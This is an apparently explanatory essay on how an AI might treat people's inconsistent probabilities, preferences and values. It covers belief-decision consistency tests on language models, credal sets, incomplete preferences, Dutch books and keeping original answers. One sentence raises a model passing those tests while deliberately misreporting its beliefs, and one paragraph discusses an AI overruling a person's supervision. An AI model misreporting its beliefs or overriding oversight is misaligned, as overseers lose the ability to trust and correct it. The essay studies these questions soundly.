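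An AI could also ask whether the person endorses the repair. In experiments, people often changed choices that broke a rule they had accepted, but some also went along with rules that made little sense. Endorsement is good evidence of what someone is now willing to believe, but weaker evidence of what they believed before, because the AI's question may have changed their mind. If Joe's judgment of his choices depends on whether he is in the cafeteria or at the mirror, an AI would need to ask him in more than one setting.

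### Testing stated beliefs against decisions

Decisions offer a check that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed such a check for language models. They asked models to estimate, from descriptions of patients, how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The model couldn't see its earlier answer, so it couldn't match its decision to that answer.

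If a model's stated probability summarises the information it has about a patient, its decision should contain no further information about that patient. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of a condition for each patient in a large group and diagnoses the condition in half of them. If 45% of those it diagnosed turn out to be ill, compared with 15% of the others, the model was using information that its stated probability left out. The researchers test for this first, then test whether the model's decisions shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises.

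Neither test requires the researchers to know how much weight the model gives to missing an illness or raising a false alarm, and both allow some randomness in its choices. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent who holds the stated beliefs.

The tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. The middle column shows how much the error in predicting patients' true condition fell when the researchers added the model's decision to its stated probability as a predictor. The reduction would be zero if the stated probability already captured all the information in the decision about the patient's condition.

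| Model | Average reduction in error | Tasks in which decisions clearly followed stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

A statistical test found some extra information in the decisions for every model and task, although in several cases it was too little to improve the predictions. Llama's decisions about fever moved the wrong way as its stated probabilities rose. In the other six cases without a clear result, the decisions were compatible with the stated beliefs. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the stated probabilities are imperfect but informative, especially for the stronger models.

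They also checked whether the probabilities were coherent. For example, a patient's overall chance of illness should equal the average of their chances with and without some further characteristic, weighted by how likely they are to have it. The models generally broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. So an agent can act in line with its stated beliefs even when they are incoherent, and making them coherent won't necessarily make them better describe what the agent acts on.

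Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model has the beliefs it reports. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to a theory surviving an attempt to disprove it, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting on purpose. Researchers also disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state counts as a belief only if it is supposed to be true, and that the states of a model trained purely to predict text are supposed to match the text instead. They say models can acquire beliefs through further training that rewards truthful answers.

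To adapt the method to people, researchers could ask someone for the chances of A, B and "A or B" in a few hundred local elections, then on another day let them bet on A, bet against A or decline to bet. The delay matters because people remember what they said, and stating a belief can affect what they do next. The researchers could then run the tests on both the original and the repaired answers.

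Choosing between repairs would require a further check, because both tests favour accurate figures whether or not the person believes them. If an AI replaced every answer with the actual election result, the person's bets couldn't add any information, so the repair would pass the first test automatically. It could also pass the second, since any link between the bets and the results would look like the behaviour of someone who knew the winner but often chose carelessly. The tests also can't detect a repair that stretches every answer by the same formula, such as one that always turns 66% into 70%.

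So the researchers should also offer bets at varied prices and check which figures best predict the person's choices. Someone who gives A 50% should be willing to pay 46p for a £1 ticket on A, while someone who gives A 43.3% should refuse. Attitudes to risk would blur the result, but the researchers could estimate those from bets on dice, which have known odds. If 50%, 40% and 70% predicted the person's bets on this race and others like it better than 43.3%, 33.3% and 76.7% did, the researchers would have good evidence that projection had changed the person's beliefs.

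## When should an AI leave an inconsistency in place?

If the person's answers of 50%, 40% and 70% predict their bets better than the repaired figures do, an AI describing the person should leave those answers alone. It may still need coherent figures to give advice. It can keep the original answers alongside the repaired ones, report a range, leave some options unranked, or decline to attribute a view to the person.

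### Reporting a range

Three repairs change only one answer. They put A, B and "A or B" at 50%, 20% and 70%; at 30%, 40% and 70%; or at 50%, 40% and 90%. If an AI treats all three as candidates, A ranges from 30% to 50%, B from 20% to 40%, and "A or B" from 70% to 90%. The candidates are the corners of a triangle inside the coherent set, and the triangle contains exactly the repairs that move the answers by the fewest percentage points in total. Projection by squared distance gives the triangle's centre, which is 43.3%, 33.3% and 76.7%. An AI that reports only this projection leaves out how far the candidates differ.

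Statisticians call a closed, convex set of probability distributions like this one a credal set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 28% to 70%. A set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution, and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance.

Three separate ranges contain less information than the set. A could be 30% and B could be 20%, but no candidate in the set combines the two, because "A or B" would then be only 50%. Suppose someone offers a pair of tickets for £60, one paying £100 if A wins and the other £100 if B wins. The separate ranges allow the pair to be worth as little as £50, but it is worth at least £70 under every candidate, so an AI that kept the whole set could safely recommend buying it.

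The range shows how much the person's answers disagree with each other, not how far they might be from the truth. If outsiders win half of these races, the right figure for "A or B" is 50%, well outside the range. And someone whose answers happen to fit together gets no range, however unsure they are.

Ranges are also harder to score. A forecast of 70% to 90% that A or B will win has a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.09 if one of them wins, and between 0.49 and 0.81 if neither does. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains that scoring rules need adapting to account for every distribution in the set.

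### Deciding when the candidates agree or differ

Suppose a friend offers the person a free ticket. The table shows what three possible tickets are worth under each candidate.

| Candidate (A, B, "A or B") | £100 if A wins | £100 if B wins | £60 if either wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 70% | £50 | £20 | £42 |
| 30%, 40%, 70% | £30 | £40 | £42 |
| 50%, 40%, 90% | £50 | £40 | £54 |

If the choice is between the last two tickets, the £60 one is better under every candidate, so the AI can recommend it without choosing a repair. It only has to check the triangle's three corners. Every other point in the triangle is a mixture of them, so a ticket that is better at all three is better everywhere.

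The £100 ticket on A is the better choice under two of the three candidates, and the £100 ticket on B is better under the other. A majority vote would be a poor way to decide, because nothing shows that the three candidates are equally likely to be right. The AI could tell the person that the choice depends on which answer they trust, or look for more evidence about the race.

If the AI has to choose by itself, it could compare each option's lowest expected payoff across the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes credal-set methods as evaluating choices this way. The lowest expected payoff is £30 for the ticket on A and £20 for the ticket on B, so the AI would take A.

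This cautious rule and projection lead to different decisions about the contract that costs £20 and pays £100 if neither candidate wins. Projection values the contract at £23.33, so an AI using projection should buy it. An AI using the cautious rule should not buy it, because the lowest value in the set is £10, and should not sell it for £20 either, because it might be worth £30.

An AI is safe from Dutch books if it accepts only bets that have a non-negative expected payoff under every candidate's probabilities. The accepted bets together then also have a non-negative expected payoff under any one candidate's probabilities, so they can't lose in every outcome.

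The disadvantage is that the AI can miss a sure profit. Suppose someone offers to sell the contract for £15, and an hour later someone else offers to buy one for £25. Accepting both offers would earn £10 whatever happens. An AI that applied the cautious rule to each offer separately would refuse to buy at £15 because the contract might be worth only £10, and would refuse to sell at £25 because it might be worth £30. It could avoid this only if it knew about both offers in advance and considered them together.

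### Leaving options unranked

When the candidates rank the tickets on A and B differently, the AI can record that the person has no settled preference between the tickets. Economists call such preferences incomplete. This is different from liking the tickets equally. Someone who liked them equally would choose the ticket on A if it came with an extra £1. Here, the extra £1 doesn't settle the preference, because under the second candidate the ticket on B would still be worth £9 more.

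*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) says that people often defend completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options (possibly as equal), by saying that "people, in the end, make choices". It also lists several theorists, including Robert Aumann, who deny that rationality requires completeness. A forced choice doesn't show that the person ranked the options, because they had to take something either way.

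People who judge a language model's answers usually have to pick one of two, even if they find them impossible to compare. They might then pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that such a person will look irrational to an AI that learns from these forced choices.

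Letting people answer "I can't compare these" could affect how much control they keep over an AI. In one model, an AI can act at once, do nothing or leave the decision to a person. It always accepts supervision by a fully rational person, but it accepts supervision by a less rational one only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what that person wants. Allowing that answer would therefore remove one reason for an AI to overrule someone who had made no mistake.

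The main argument against incomplete preferences is that they can cost people money. Suppose someone can't rank flat A against flat B, but would rather pay £900 a month for A than £950. They swap A at £900 for B, and then B for A at £950. They have no objection to either swap, but they end up paying £50 more a month for the flat they started with. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Gustafsson (2022) gives the most extensive version of this argument, and uses completeness to argue for the other standard rules of rational preference.

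But if the person remembers giving up A at £900, they can refuse to take it back at £950. Petersen (2023) proposed a rule for sequences of choices that protects people with incomplete preferences from all such losses.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that many decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill in the gaps and get a consistent ranking. The preferences about the flats meet this requirement, since B could go above both versions of A, below both, or between them. A preference cycle fails it because no consistent ranking can include all three of its preferences. An AI therefore has a better reason to leave a gap than to leave a cycle.

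### Declining to attribute a view

Sometimes even a range attributes too much to the person. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to A winning a race, to B winning it, and to "A or B" winning it. Keeping each pair of answers in turn and working out the third gives a range of 0% to 50% for A and for B, and 50% to 100% for "A or B". But if they said 50% each time because they had never thought about the race, these ranges don't describe any view they hold. The AI should record that they have no view, and if it needs a forecast, it should make its own and label it as such.

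Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking about a preference can help to create it, so an AI should also be careful with constructed preferences. They also describe preferences as layered, from immediate wants to goals, long-term commitments and general values. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette now and want to be a non-smoker. The AI should store these preferences separately, because averaging them into a weak desire to smoke would describe neither.

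Preferences also change with age and circumstances. If a person's answer today contradicts one they gave last year, they may have changed their mind. In that case, the AI can use the new answer without reconciling it with the old one.

### When values conflict

When beliefs about facts contradict each other, at least one is false. Paris can't be both west and east of Prague. Queloz (2025) argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that contradictions about values may be different. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values, some of them incompatible, and that no common unit or general rule settles every conflict between them.

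For example, honesty may require someone to tell a friend a painful truth, while kindness requires them to keep quiet. The person can notice this conflict without becoming less confident in either value. If they tell the truth, they may still regret the hurt and apologise for it. An AI that had deleted kindness from its record of the person's values to make them consistent couldn't explain the apology. Queloz warns that filtering moral data for consistency can distort an AI's picture of what people value.

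He thinks an AI can help by listing the values at stake, but that the person still has to judge what matters most to them. His example is a choice between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. The two may be "on a par", meaning neither is better, but they aren't equal enough to decide by tossing a coin.

Some moral theories deny that such conflicts are real. Queloz describes a Kantian view on which nobody can have two obligations that they can't fulfil together, so when two obligations seem to conflict, one of them isn't a real obligation. Utilitarians measure both options on a single scale. If either theory is right, the person has made a mistake that an AI could correct.

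An AI often doesn't have to choose between conflicting considerations. It can store both "honesty counts in favour of telling" and "kindness counts against telling", because they don't contradict each other. The person contradicts themselves only if they conclude that, all things considered, they should tell and also that they shouldn't. Pluralism is a good reason to keep conflicting considerations, but a weaker reason to keep conflicting verdicts on the same case.

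In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (2026), Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues defend some inconsistency in language models' own moral behaviour. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each, inconsistency is sometimes justified and even desirable. They still regard consistency as a good default, but think a model may depart from it if it has a recognisable moral or contextual reason and is transparent about that reason.

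An AI could apply the same test to people's judgments. Someone who accepts lying about a surprise party but not about a diagnosis can easily explain the difference. The person who gave a harm rating of 100 to one request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request probably can't explain why. The AI should leave the first pair of judgments alone and ask about the second.

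Stenseke and colleagues also criticise recent benchmarks for treating moral consistency as always good. *TrolleyBench*, a benchmark of ethical consistency, gives models yes-or-no questions about dilemmas, follows up with clarifications and contradictions, and scores how much the answers conflict and vary. Such a score alone can't show whether a model had a good reason to change its answer.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) takes the stricter position that a model must be internally coherent before anyone can align it with human values. In its most extreme setting, models were inconsistent 78% of the time, although the study used only a few moral scenarios. But it held the scenario and the ethical framework fixed, which rules out the most obvious good reasons for a different verdict. Much of this inconsistency would probably also fail the test that Stenseke and colleagues propose.

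A judgment can be worth keeping even if the person who holds it can't explain it. The essay *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, on the blog Minding Our Way, describes Bob, who doesn't want to help Alice with her homework but can't say why. It warns against "false consistency", in which people silence all but one of their conflicting desires and lose any information their intuitions contained. An AI may ask Bob about his reluctance, but it shouldn't discard it just because he can't explain it.

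### The case for repair

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI that copies people's inconsistent preferences imitates their oversights instead of serving their interests. It recommends building widely accepted rules, such as transitivity, into the AI. In one method it describes, the AI infers every preference that transitivity implies after each answer. If someone prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C, the AI infers without asking that they prefer A to C.

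If a person chooses A over B and B over C, an AI can infer that they prefer A to C without asking. This saves questions, but it can hide a preference cycle. Someone who would also choose C over A looks consistent only because the AI stopped asking, and their ranking depends on which two questions came first. Starting with A against B and B against C puts A at the top, while starting with B against C and C against A puts B at the top.

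A stronger argument for repair is that contradictory beliefs can lead to contradictory actions, even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose an assistant sees that the person's figures for A and B leave only a 10% chance that anyone else will win, so it books a hall for a party with the winner. The next day it looks up the person's 70% for "A or B", decides that a 30% chance of an outsider winning is too high, and cancels. The person loses the deposit although nothing about the race has changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work suggesting that competition between traders may protect people from some bad bets, but it wouldn't prevent this loss.

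An assistant also has to reach a decision eventually. If it answers every request with a range, it leaves the person to do the work they wanted help with. But deciding whether to book the hall requires only a figure to act on, so the assistant doesn't have to erase the answers that disagree with that figure.

### Repairing at the moment of decision

An AI could store people's original answers and make them consistent only when it has to act. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, describe a similar option for language models, in which developers discard outputs that break a consistency rule while the model is running. They mainly recommend training models to give consistent answers to related questions. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and warn that too much consistency could make them rigid in tasks that need flexibility.

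An AI that waits can still fall for a Dutch book, depending on how it makes the repair. Suppose its answers are 50%, 40% and 70%, and an opponent offers it the bets from the original Dutch book one at a time, with the ticket on "A or B" last.

| What the AI does for each offer | Bets it accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up only the answer about that event | All three | Loses 20p whatever happens |
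| Looks up that answer, but refuses any bet that would complete a sure loss | A and B | Gains 10p if A or B wins, loses 90p if neither does |
| Projects all three answers before replying | None | No gain or loss |

An AI that only checks for a sure loss can still make bad bets. In the second row, it has paid 90p for tickets that are worth only 76.7p according to the projection. Projecting all the linked answers each time works better, because the AI then bets on the same coherent probabilities throughout.

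This protection can fail if an opponent asks the person more questions between bets. Suppose the AI pays 76p for a ticket on "A or B", which is worth 76.7p under the projection. The opponent then asks the person how likely it is that neither candidate will win, and they answer 30%, which already follows from their 70% for "A or B". If the AI counts this answer as a separate opinion, the projection for "A or B" drops to 74%, so the AI sells the ticket back for 75p and loses 1p whoever wins. To prevent this, the AI should change its figures only when it receives new information.

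The threat of exploitation is a reason to make linked decisions coherent, but not to overwrite the person's answers. An AI that kept the original answers, and always repaired the same complete list in the same way, would accept exactly the same bets as one that had stored only the repaired figures. The practical difficulty is finding all the linked answers every time it acts. An AI that does this often could also save the repaired figures and recalculate them when an answer changes.

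### What the original answers preserve

Different answers can lead to the same repair. If someone gives A 40%, B 30% and "A or B" 80%, minimizing squared distance again produces 43.3%, 33.3% and 76.7%. Their figure for "A or B" was 10 points above the sum of the other two, whereas in the original example it was 20 points below. A third person might have given the repaired figures from the start. If the AI stores only the repaired figures, it can't tell which of these answers a person gave or how inconsistent they were.

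The loss matters most when someone withdraws an answer. Suppose the person in the A/B example says they misread the question about "A or B". With the original answers, the AI can delete the 70% and return to 50% for A and 40% for B, which imply 90%. If it has only the repaired figures, deleting the 76.7% leaves 43.3% and 33.3%, which still add up to 76.7% because the mistaken answer has already lowered the figures for A and B. The AI would then value the contract on "neither" at £23.33 and buy it for £20, although the person's remaining answers make it worth only £10.

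Adding an answer causes less trouble. If the person later gives "neither" a 20% chance, repairing by squared distance gives the same figures whether the AI starts from the original or the repaired answers. But the AI needs the original answers if it later changes how much it trusts each one or uses a different divergence.

A useful record would therefore contain the exact wording of each question, the answer, the date, any reason the person gave, and the method that produced the repaired figures. This record would hold more personal information than the repaired figures alone, and a reader might mistake a casual remark for a considered opinion. The person who gave the answers should be able to see the entries, mark any they no longer stand by, and delete any they don't want the AI to keep.
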